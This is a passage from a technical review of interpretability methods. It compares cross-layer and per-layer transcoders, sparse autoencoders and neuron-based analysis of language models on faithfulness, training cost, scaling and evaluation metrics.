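Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has the neurons ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), plus the same pair for c and d. If a is 1 and b is −1, the first neuron outputs 1. If a and b are equal, both neurons output 0. The network then needs a second step, in which the second layer adds the four values and computes ReLU(sum − 1). The result is 1 only when both XORs are true.

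Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer features ever activated. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true and wrote the correct outputs for both layers. This CLT therefore represents the second layer as using nothing from the first. In the real network, the second layer's neuron has to combine the first layer's results, and the network can't give the answer without it.

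A per-layer transcoder also reconstructed everything perfectly, and it preserved the second step. It had to produce the second layer's output from that layer's own features, and after training these took the four intermediate values as input, as the original neuron does.

The sparsity penalty causes the difference. Suppose a first-layer feature is already active and writes a vector of length 1. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to the second layer, the length of its joined decoder increases from 1 to √2, about 1.41. Activating a separate second-layer feature instead would bring the total decoder length to 2. The tanh function further reduces the added penalty for writing to both layers, because a strongly active feature is already close to the maximum penalty.

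Olah argues that an ordinary transcoder can't differ too much from the model's computation because it replaces one step at a time. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) loosens that constraint by letting an early feature supply the output of a much later layer. But per-layer transcoders aren't a neutral standard for comparison either, since the one in Olah's absolute-value example memorised an input.

The Boolean network is an extreme case, because a lookup table for 16 inputs is tiny. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may not work for more complicated computations, so they looked for signs of the shortcuts in real models. In GPT-2 Small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly under otherwise matched conditions had similar numbers of active features in every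 layer. The imbalance therefore comes from the cross-layer design, not the activations.

They also compared a public CLT for Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders on several dozen prompts. In the CLT graphs, nearly all the positive influence on the top prediction came from features in the first two layers. In the per-layer graphs, the influence built up steadily with depth. This result fits their argument but doesn't prove it, since a CLT that works as intended should also attribute persistent information to the layer where it first appears. The two dictionaries also come from different projects with different training methods.

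Their most concrete example is the text of the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of late features promotes forms of the word "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 other texts containing such lists, and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

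Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT. Its graph ran almost directly from the earliest layers to the answer, which suggests that the model just reproduces memorised licence text. The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines memorised text with general grammar. The steering results support the per-layer account, because the verb features also affect the original model on other texts. However, this is only one example, and the researchers acknowledge that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

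One reader of an early online version asked whether the missing step mattered, given that a single MLP layer could compute the same Boolean function. The researchers answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and that network used two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. That test would be useful because perfect reconstruction on the 16 training inputs doesn't show how far the lookup table generalises.

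Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders. The penalty for writing to two layers would then be 2, the same as for using two features. They had not yet tried this, but a reader who tested it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, though there may be no ideal number of layers. When Lindsey and colleagues limited crosscoder features to a window of layers, the loss changed steadily with the window's width, and no width stood out as the best compromise between performance and compute.

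### Cross-layer decoders and neurons

If writing to later layers lets a CLT depart from the original model, features that do more of it might resemble the model's neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on two public CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated

cross-layer ratio = Σ_{later layers} ‖dᵢ^ℓ‖² / Σ_{own and later layers} ‖dᵢ^ℓ‖²

A feature that writes vectors of equal length to its own layer and three later ones has a ratio of 0.75. This ratio was then compared with the similarity between the feature's encoder and the closest effective encoder of a neuron in the layer the feature reads from.

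The correlation was negative in all four layers examined in each model, ranging from −0.59 to −0.93. Features that didn't resemble a neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of features resembled neurons and had ratios of around 0.5.

Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model's computation. But they call their investigation preliminary, note that it covers only two narrow models, and do not say whether the features that don't match neurons are faithful.

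That caution is justified, because a perfectly faithful CLT could show the same correlation. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so a feature that copies one would probably write little to later layers. A feature that several layers compute together would have to write to all of them and might not resemble any single neuron, so the correlation can't be used to distinguish it from a shortcut.

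Lange and colleagues describe an intervention that could show whether two layers compute a feature in parallel or the later layer depends on the earlier one's result. It blocks the information that one layer passes to the next but leaves both layers running. The behaviour should persist if the layers work in parallel and fail if the later one depends on the earlier, as it does in the Boolean network.

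## What does each method cost, and how far has it been scaled?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes a lot of compute to train, mainly because of the extra decoders that let it write to later layers. Besides training a dictionary, researchers may have to store activations on disk, compute thousands of gradients for each prompt they study, and run another model to describe the features. Methods that use existing neurons need no dictionary training, but they still require work on each prompt, and some require a lot.

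### Counting the parameters

In a model with a residual stream of width d, a residual-stream SAE or a transcoder with M features has 2dM parameters, ignoring biases and thresholds, because each feature needs an encoder row and a decoder column of length d. If the model has L layers, training a separate SAE or transcoder of this size for every layer brings the total to 2LdM.

A CLT has the same encoders, with LdM parameters, but more decoders. A feature in the first layer writes to all L layers, a feature in the second to L − 1, and so on down to one. These numbers add up to L(L + 1)/2, so the total is

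LdM + L(L + 1)dM/2

This is (L + 3)/4 times the size of the per-layer set, so the ratio grows with the number of layers. The table gives the counts for the two dictionary sizes that *CLT-Forge* used: 24,576 features per layer for GPT-2 (12 layers, width 768) and 65,536 for Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers, width 2,048).

| | Parameters | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE or transcoder | 2dM | 0.04 billion | 0.27 billion |
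| Per-layer set | 2LdM | 0.45 billion | 4.3 billion |
| CLT | LdM + L(L + 1)dM/2 | 1.7 billion | 20.4 billion |

The CLT for Llama has more than fifteen times as many parameters as the model it describes. At two bytes each, they take up 41 GB. Training also keeps a gradient and, with the Adam optimiser, two running averages for every parameter. At the same precision that makes 163 GB, more than two 80 GB GPUs can hold, so *CLT-Forge* divides the features among eight. (Its own parameter count for this model, 27.4 billion, assumes 98,304 features per layer and leaves out one matrix per layer.)

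Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so transcoders with 262,144 features per layer have about 175 billion parameters in total. A CLT with the same number of features would have 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many. This is probably why McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters but CLTs only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion.

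These ratios assume equal numbers of features. Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT needs far fewer features than per-layer transcoders to reach the same performance, which roughly offsets the extra decoder vectors each feature needs. They also suggest a design with fewer parameters, in which all features share one linear map between each pair of layers. Each feature would then need only one decoder vector, and the shared maps would convert it for later layers. For Llama 3.2 1B, the 120 maps would add 0.5 billion parameters to the per-layer set, whereas separate decoders add 16.1 billion. The design rests only on a conjecture about where most of a CLT's benefit comes from.

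SNMF, which factors one layer's neuron activations into groups, learns far fewer numbers than an SAE. For k groups over d_a neurons, it learns d_a × k numbers to define the groups. In the largest setting that *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* benchmarked on Llama 3.1 8B, this is 14,336 × 400, or 5.7 million, of which only 1% are nonzero. An SAE with 65,536 features on the same activations would have 1.9 billion parameters.

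However, SNMF also learns k coefficients for every token, one for each group. With 400 groups, that means 1.6 million coefficients for 200 sentences of 20 tokens, and it would mean 123 billion for the 307 million tokens that *CLT-Forge* used on Llama. SNMF therefore takes little compute and memory partly because researchers have applied it to so little text. Processing the tokens in batches would avoid holding all the coefficients in memory, but 400 groups would probably be too few for such varied text.

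### Recording the activations

Training transcoders for every layer, whether cross-layer or not, requires each MLP's input and output on every training token, which is 2Ld numbers per token. For Llama 3.2 1B, that is 65,536 numbers per token, or about 20 trillion over 307 million tokens.

Researchers can recompute these activations whenever training needs them, or save them to disk. Saving them is worthwhile if they are used repeatedly, for example in several runs with different settings. *CLT-Forge* reports that the activations for its Llama run take up about 20 terabytes uncompressed, although they would take up 40 at two bytes per number. Rounding each number to eight bits and compressing the result reduced the 20 terabytes to about 4. The rounding causes a reconstruction error of 12.5%. That seems large given that the finished CLT leaves about 25% of the variance unexplained, but the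 two figures may use different measures.

Training a dictionary for a single layer requires only that layer's activations. Saving activations for every layer takes no more computation than saving them for one, because the model has to run anyway, but the data to move and store grows with the number of layers. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, roughly 5,500 times the 20 terabytes of the Llama run.

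### Training time

A common rule of thumb is that training a network takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. Together with the parameter formula, this closely reproduces Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for open models. For example, a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features across its 26 layers has about 67 billion parameters, so training it on a billion tokens would take 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations. Their estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁰, or about 210 hours on one H100 GPU running at half its maximum speed.

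Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B would take an estimated 3,844 H100-hours for 3 billion tokens. That is 18 times as long as for a CLT with one-sixth as many parameters trained on one-third as many tokens.

*CLT-Forge* gives figures for two completed runs, each on eight H100s:

| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
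| Time | 5 h 4 min | 17 h 35 min |
| GPU-hours | 41 | 141 |
| L0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Variance explained | 75% | 74.6% |

At half the maximum speed, the rule of thumb gives 21 GPU-hours for the Llama run, about a seventh of the actual time. The Gemma estimates therefore seem to be based on much more efficient training than a small research group should expect. They also cover only one run, and finding good settings usually takes several.

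A transcoder for one layer takes much less compute to train. Shabalin and Piotrowski typically trained one for Gemma 3 4B in about three hours on one H200 GPU. But the experiments in their paper took 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours in total, mostly for training transcoders and for recording activations to test how well features and neurons detect concepts. They would have needed to record activations even if they had studied only neurons.

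Part of a CLT's training time goes into moving data between GPUs. In Ameisen and colleagues' implementation, each GPU holds some of the features and computes their contributions to the MLP outputs, and the GPUs then add up their results. A CLT does the same amount of arithmetic per GPU as a per-layer transcoder but needs L times as much network bandwidth. The researchers therefore advise spending more time optimising communication when training a CLT.

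### Skipping inactive features

Much of the arithmetic in a CLT is unnecessary. If 23 of 65,536 features are active, ordinary matrix multiplication still multiplies the decoder vectors of the other 65,513 by zero. Sparse kernels are GPU programs that avoid this by looking up only the active features. They matter most for CLTs, where each feature has many decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels could reduce the total arithmetic by a factor of up to L/2, but had not used them.

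Skipping inactive features reduces decoding time by less than it reduces computation, because GPUs are much faster at large, regular multiplications than at scattered lookups. In *CLT-Forge*'s measurements, with a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, sparse decoding was faster than ordinary decoding only when fewer than about 100 features were active. With a dictionary 8 times as wide, the threshold was about 20 active features. Far more features are active early in training, so the library starts with ordinary decoding and switches to sparse decoding when L0 is low enough. In the Llama run, L0 fell below 100 about a third of the way through.

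McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels for Gemma Scope 2, which made the computation for a multi-layer dictionary grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, so they had to split the decoder weights across many devices.

They also saved time by building multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained. They went through the layers in order, and whenever they selected a feature, they excluded the most similar features in later layers. Otherwise, the combined dictionary would have included the same concept once for each layer where it appears. The combined dictionary started with many active features, and training gradually lowered the number over 50,000 steps.

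In one crosscoder that began this way, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations of what a multi-layer dictionary needs. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features stay close to their starting directions even when those are random, so the similarity may just mean training didn't move the features far.

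### The cost of each prompt

A dictionary needs to be trained only once, and anyone who downloads a public one avoids that step, but studying each prompt takes more compute. To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues run a backward pass from each active feature to find what influenced it, so the compute grows with the number of active features. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token. A full graph for a 20-token prompt would take about 4,700 backward passes, though each can skip the layers after its feature. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the model's output and trace back only the features that influence it most.

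The researcher then has to read the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a graph completeness of 0.87, where 1 is best. Pruning it to 55 nodes, the default, lowered its completeness to 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

RelP scores all of a model's neurons with a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients with ten steps needs ten. RelP seems to lose little accuracy on the highest-scoring neurons. In Pythia 1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that RelP and eight-step integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the 50 highest-scoring neurons. Both methods also ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35.

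Two versions of RelP, which differ in how they credit effects that pass through later MLPs, agree less on lower-ranked neurons. They shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. A single pass gives only the neurons' scores. Finding the connections between neurons takes many more passes, as it does for features.

Shilov and colleagues find neuron communities without a dictionary, but the search takes a lot of computation. They computed gradients on 10 million prompts to find the communities and used another 10 million to test them. Each test covers every run of consecutive entries in the list of layers where a community has neurons. A community with neurons in ten layers has 55 such runs, and each run requires three interventions, so testing one community on one prompt takes up to 165 modified passes through the model.

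At this scale, only the simple gradient-based score is practical to compute, but it seems good enough for finding candidate neurons. On arithmetic prompts, the top 40 neurons ranked by this score included 61% to 93% of the addition neurons that earlier research found with a more elaborate method.

### Describing the features

Descriptions cost much less than training. Paulo and colleagues reported a cost of $200 per million features. At that rate, describing all 30 million features of the Haiku CLT would cost about $6,000. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, or about 918,000 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations count separately, and describing all of those units would cost a little under $200.

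These figures don't include testing the descriptions or finding the texts that activate each feature. *CLT-Forge* finds those texts in a single pass over about 10 million tokens, with each GPU handling its own share of the features. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of how interpretable neurons and features are took 50,000 to 80,000 calls to a language model judge, plus about 40 GPU-hours to record activations.

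### Do more features give a better explanation?

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on their 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, starting from 300,000 features in each case. These are the largest:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
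| L0 | 88 | 235 |

The Haiku CLT had three times as many features as the smaller model's CLT, but it still had almost twice the error and needed more than twice as many active features. So a dictionary that works well for a small model may be far too small for a more capable one.

Within each model, larger CLTs had a better trade-off between error and sparsity, and their features scored higher on automated interpretability. The larger CLTs also trained for longer, so the benefit of size can't be separated from the benefit of extra training in these results. Graph completeness and replacement scores rose too, but each increase in size added less.

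Larger dictionaries did not improve faithfulness. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the directions of the resulting effects matched slightly less well for larger dictionaries, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more. A larger CLT can therefore predict the MLPs' outputs better without more accurately showing how the model responds to a change.

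Widening a dictionary also takes many more parameters for each additional feature that recurs between training runs. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, going from 32,768 to 1,048,576 features raised the number of recurring features only from 9,800 to 22,000. The smallest transcoder has about 17,000 parameters per recurring feature. The widening added 5.2 billion parameters, or about 426,000 for each of the 12,200 additional recurring features. The recurring features' share of all activations fell from 29.6% to 13.7%.

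Wider transcoders covered more of the layer's neurons. The share of neurons whose output direction closely matched that of some feature rose from 78% with 32,768 features to 93% with 262,144, then stopped rising as more features were added.

Doubling the width of JumpReLU transcoders from 524,288 to 1,048,576 features did not increase the number of features active at least once in a sample of text, which went from about 263,000 to 262,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest the cause may be their training set-up, in which wider dictionaries start with smaller encoder weights. If so, other JumpReLU dictionaries may not have the same limit.

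A wide dictionary can still be useful to someone who needs very specific features. In Gemma Scope 2, wider SAEs reconstructed activations better with no significant effect on interpretability scores. But on the download page for one of the collections, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google generally recommends SAEs with about 65,000 or 262,000 features, though it also offers versions with a million.

### Mixture-of-experts models

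Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most leading open models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which changes the comparison between dictionaries and neurons because each layer has many more neurons. The two mixture-of-experts models in the table have routed experts, which are small MLPs that each process only some tokens, and a shared expert that processes every token.

| | Neurons per layer | Transcoder features per neuron, for 262,144 features |
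|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (dense) | 10,240 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B (dense) | 21,504 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (mixture of experts) | 92,224 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 131,584 | 2.0 |

If each gated neuron counts as two features, one for each sign, a transcoder of this width for Qwen3.5 could copy nearly every neuron but would have no features left for anything else. The one Shabalin and Piotrowski trained covered only a quarter of the neurons, or 44% when its features were initialized from neuron directions.

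Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, which they say in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. That seems too strong. If the factor means features per neuron, a transcoder for Qwen3.5 would need about 526,000 features per layer, or 2.2 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 3 27B with about five times as many parameters. The better objection is that such a transcoder might add little to the model's own neurons, which researchers can use without training anything, but Shabalin and Piotrowski have tested this on only one layer of one model.

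Using neurons in these models takes less compute than you'd expect from the total neuron counts, because most experts don't run on any given token. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the shared expert and the eight experts chosen for each token have 7,744 neurons, about 8% of those in the layer.

The important neurons may also be concentrated in a few experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski built neuron graphs for 23 short prompts on Gemma 4 and measured how unequally influence was divided among each layer's experts. On a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (all influence in one expert), the average was 0.92, compared with 0.62 if the eight chosen experts had contributed equally on every token. Two experts accounted for more than half of the routed experts' total influence.

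In most layers, the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts combined. In the last five layers, no neurons from routed experts survived pruning. The researchers don't know whether the routed experts really matter so little there or whether the graphs underestimate their influence.

### The largest models so far

In late 2026, the largest model with a clearly identified public dictionary on Neuronpedia is Llama 3.3 70B, for which Goodfire released an SAE. The site also lists SAE collections for the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families and an SAE for Olmo 3 32B. Neuronpedia hosts other kinds of interpretability tools too, so a listed model may not have a dictionary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, is in the list of models, but none of the listed releases is identified as a dictionary for it.

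An SAE for a very large model may cover only one layer. Gemma Scope 2 covers smaller models much more completely. For each of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, it has SAEs at three sites in every layer, transcoders for every MLP, and crosscoders that span four layers. Its dictionaries have over a trillion parameters in total. McDougall and colleagues also made versions for the chat models with little compute, by continuing to train the existing dictionaries on the chat models' own responses.

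Coverage of larger models matters because some behaviours don't appear in small ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested whether Qwen 3 models choose "a" or "an" to match a word they have yet to produce. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right choice is "an", because "accountant" comes next. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Among the models with transcoders, only the 14-billion-parameter one chose "an" reliably. The researchers used per-layer transcoders to trace how it does this, in what they call the largest study of feature circuits on open models. They could examine only the behaviour of the 32-billion-parameter model, because the transcoders they used stop at 14 billion.

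Neuron-based methods could in principle run on any model with available weights, yet most tests have used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters:

| Method | Largest model tested |
|---|---|
| SNMF | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Neuron communities | Llama 3.1 8B |
| IterD modules | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Functional networks from ICA | Llama 2 7B |
| Neurons on the SAEBench tests | Gemma 2 9B |
| RelP circuits and graphs | Gemma 3 27B (dense); Qwen3-Coder-Next (mixture of experts, a few graphs read by hand) |

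Shilov and colleagues also cite Tigges et al. (2026), who found evidence of sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote short descriptions that predict when its neurons are strongly active.

The experiment on Gemma 3 27B gives an idea of how much work a neuron study takes at that size. Shabalin and Piotrowski wanted to find neurons behind the model's expressions of distress, which become common when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They computed a direction in the residual stream that separates distressed from calm responses, added it to a short prompt, and used RelP to find about 100 candidate neurons at each of four positions. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to select the candidates that seemed related to emotion, which left 41.

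Multiplying the output weights of these neurons by −4 lowered the share of conversations rated as clearly distressed from 66% to 31%, while scores on the MMLU and TruthfulQA benchmarks stayed the same to three decimal places. The whole case study took about nine hours of GPU time.

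## Why do comparisons of the same methods disagree?

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with the model's own neurons and found that both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders did substantially better on every measure. A year later, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a model limited to a few dozen active neurons per layer can match the original model's predictions more closely than a model whose MLPs are replaced with transcoders. Both results are probably right, because the two groups used different rules to limit the number of active neurons, only one group trained the neurons, and they evaluated the results with different measures.

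### Two neuron baselines

To use neurons as a sparse set of features, researchers need a rule for dropping most of them on each token. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero. They try a range of thresholds, because a higher one keeps fewer neurons but approximates the MLP less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead keep the k neurons with the largest absolute activations in each layer, with k between 32 and 128. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features.

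A fixed threshold and a top-k rule differ most when activations grow with depth. Suppose the three strongest activations are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in an early layer and 5, 4 and 3 in a late one. A threshold of 1 keeps all three in the late layer and none in the early one, while a top-k rule with k = 2 keeps two in each. In Qwen 3, the weakest activation that the top-k rule keeps is about ten times as large in late layers as in early ones. A threshold on the signed value also removes every negative activation, and in gated MLPs strong negative activations are about as common as strong positive ones. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much either effect hurt the 2025 baseline, because the models' weights are not public.

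The choice of rule can't explain the whole conflict, though. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used the top-k rule on Gemma 3 4B without any training, the neurons lost to transcoders both on reconstruction and on prediction, just as they had in 2025. The results diverged only after the researchers added a trained linear correction:

ŷ = Wy + b

Here y is the summed output of the neurons that remain, W is a square matrix that starts as the identity, and b is a constant vector. Since y = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, the correction is the same as

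ŷ = Σᵢ aᵢ(Wvᵢ) + b

It therefore leaves each neuron's activation alone but changes the direction the neuron writes. The result is in effect a narrow transcoder that uses the model's own neurons as its encoder. Its output directions no longer exactly match the model's own, so the neurons are slightly less grounded in the model, and the method now requires training.

Training the corrections is a small job compared with training a dictionary. For Gemma 3 4B, W has about 6.6 million entries per layer, whereas a transcoder with 262,144 features has 1.3 billion parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections for 10,000 steps on short passages of web text.

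Such a small correction may help so much because the errors it fixes are systematic. Thousands of weak neurons can add up to a large contribution that hardly changes from token to token, and b can restore that part. Gemma 3 also has a normalisation step after each MLP, which rescales the output to a standard size. If the remaining neurons give a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to the true output, rescaling both to length 10 gives a squared error of 100 + 100 − 2 × 100 × 0.4 = 120, which is larger than the output's own squared length of 100. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this step is probably why the reconstruction error (FVU) of uncorrected neurons was above 1.

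### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

With the correction, the neurons beat the transcoders on KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, p, with those of the replacement, q:

KL = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the replacement gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

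The neurons still had a much higher FVU than the transcoders. The two measures can diverge because FVU weights each direction by its variance. Suppose an MLP's output varies along two directions, with a variance of 9 along one that later layers don't use and 1 along one that determines the next word. A method that reproduces only the first direction has an FVU of 0.1 but gets the predictions wrong, while one that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.9 but predicts perfectly.

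Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. They trained the correction partly on KL divergence, whereas developers usually train transcoders only to reconstruct MLP outputs while keeping few features active. This gave the neurons an advantage on KL divergence, the measure on which they scored better. Earlier work had shown that training SAEs on the model's output probabilities greatly reduces the damage they do to its predictions. A transcoder with the same kind of correction might match or outperform the neurons.

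It is also unclear how far the neurons lag behind transcoders on FVU. Shabalin and Piotrowski write in the main text that a skip connection from the layer's input closes some of the gap. But in the appendix, which covers several models, they place transcoders between neurons with only the basic correction and neurons that also have the skip connection. That would mean neurons with both reconstruct better than transcoders.

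Ameisen and colleagues instead measured how often the replacement model's most likely token matched the original model's on prompts of moderate difficulty. This measure ignores probability changes that leave the top token in place, but a tiny change can affect it when two tokens are nearly tied. It may therefore rank methods differently from KL divergence.

### Readable at the top, muddled below

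In the sorting test, a language model reads ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then assigns an eleventh passage to one of the two units. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 500 trials for each setting with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

When the ten passages were those with the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. Neurons did noticeably worse when each unit's recorded activations were divided into ten equal groups, from weak to strong, and one passage was taken from each. Keeping more neurons per token made their results even worse, since the extra activations are the weak ones.

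The test requires only that two units be distinguishable, so a high score doesn't prove that a unit has a single meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to both tax law and football would be easy to tell from one that responds to French poetry. A score near 80% from 500 trials also has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a difference of less than about five points between two methods could easily be due to chance.

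Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that neurons become easier to interpret as their activations get stronger. They therefore set the activation threshold for their neuron graphs at roughly the point where neurons were as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries, which left weaker, less interpretable activity out of the graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead matched the number of active units (L0). Neither choice is wrong, but matching interpretability makes neurons look incomplete, while matching L0 makes them look less interpretable.

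### Detecting a concept without representing it

On the 113 probing tasks where neurons matched or beat transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it. With one unit per probe, the neurons' average lead ranged from 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B. The lead shrank when probes could use more units. In a slightly different version of the comparison, the neurons' lead in Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.070 with one unit to 0.031 with sixteen.

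These scores are somewhat inflated for both methods, because the researchers picked the layer that scored best on the test texts for each task. The more basic problem is that a unit can pass by responding to anything that correlates with the concept, as Ye and colleagues showed with their untrained model.

The test on two-word phrases shows this problem. For each phrase, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,600 examples containing it and 800 of each word without the other. The neurons' mean AUC was 0.988, which is nearly perfect, but the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the right phrase.

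The two figures seem to describe different probes. In the layer-by-layer results, a single neuron of Gemma 3 4B scores only 0.85 to 0.89, and it takes eight neurons to reach 0.98 or 0.99. But the check on the strongest example concerns a single neuron.

A probe on several neurons can detect a phrase even when none of them represents it. Suppose one neuron is active whenever the current word is "security" and another whenever the previous word is "social". Half of the negative examples activate only the first neuron, and the other half activate only the second. Each neuron alone separates the phrase from half of the negative examples and ties on the rest, so its AUC is 0.75. If activations are 0 or 1, the sum of the two is 2 for the full phrase and 1 for every negative example, which gives an AUC of 1. A probe on both neurons therefore detects "social security" perfectly, although the model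 may have no single unit for it.

The match rate separates transcoders from each other as well as from neurons:

| Units | Strongest example contains the phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 transcoder | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder trained at several widths at once | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons of routed experts only | 20.1% |
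| Gemma 4 26B A4B, all neurons | 0.9% |

The two Qwen transcoders had similar AUCs but very different match rates, so the advantage of 75.6% to zero depends heavily on the transcoder's training and doesn't hold for transcoders in general.

The last two rows show a further weakness in the search procedure. The set of all neurons includes the routed experts' neurons, so it contains every neuron that matched a phrase in the smaller set. Yet when the researchers searched the larger set, the match rate fell from 20.1% to 0.9%, and the AUC of single neurons fell too. The procedure must have chosen worse neurons when better ones were available. This could also explain some of the failures of dense models' neurons, but those neurons matched none of 1,500 phrases, so it is unlikely that many good candidates existed.

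### When neurons lose in graphs

On attribution graphs, the two groups partly agree. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared replacement scores on 30 prompts at matched L0 (the number of active units per token). The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output avoids the error nodes. At an L0 of 10 to 100, the range researchers use in practice, the public Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. Whether transcoders beat neurons can therefore depend on whose transcoders are tested.

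A graph that includes every neuron gets a perfect replacement score of 1 because it has no error left, but nobody could read it. The replacement score resembles FVU more than KL divergence. Error nodes lower it even if their errors cancel out before reaching the output, because the calculation ignores the signs of the arrows. The neurons' poor replacement scores are therefore consistent with their good KL divergence.

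A graph with a low score can still be useful. The distress neurons of Gemma 3 27B were found using such a graph, and Ameisen and colleagues themselves expected graphs of raw neurons to yield "plenty of interesting insights".

### Would random features score as well?

A difference between two methods' scores is hard to interpret without knowing what a method would score if it had found nothing. Researchers have built baselines for this by randomising either the language model or the dictionary.

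Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took the first approach. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

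SAEs can score well on the control, a network with random weights, because it still treats the same word in the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "cat" that is real and easy to describe, even though the network has not learned anything about cats. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, while in the random models it generally stayed low. The usual average score doesn't reveal this difference.

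Model size also matters, because a test that works on a small model may stop working on a larger one. The gap between trained and random weights was clearer in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

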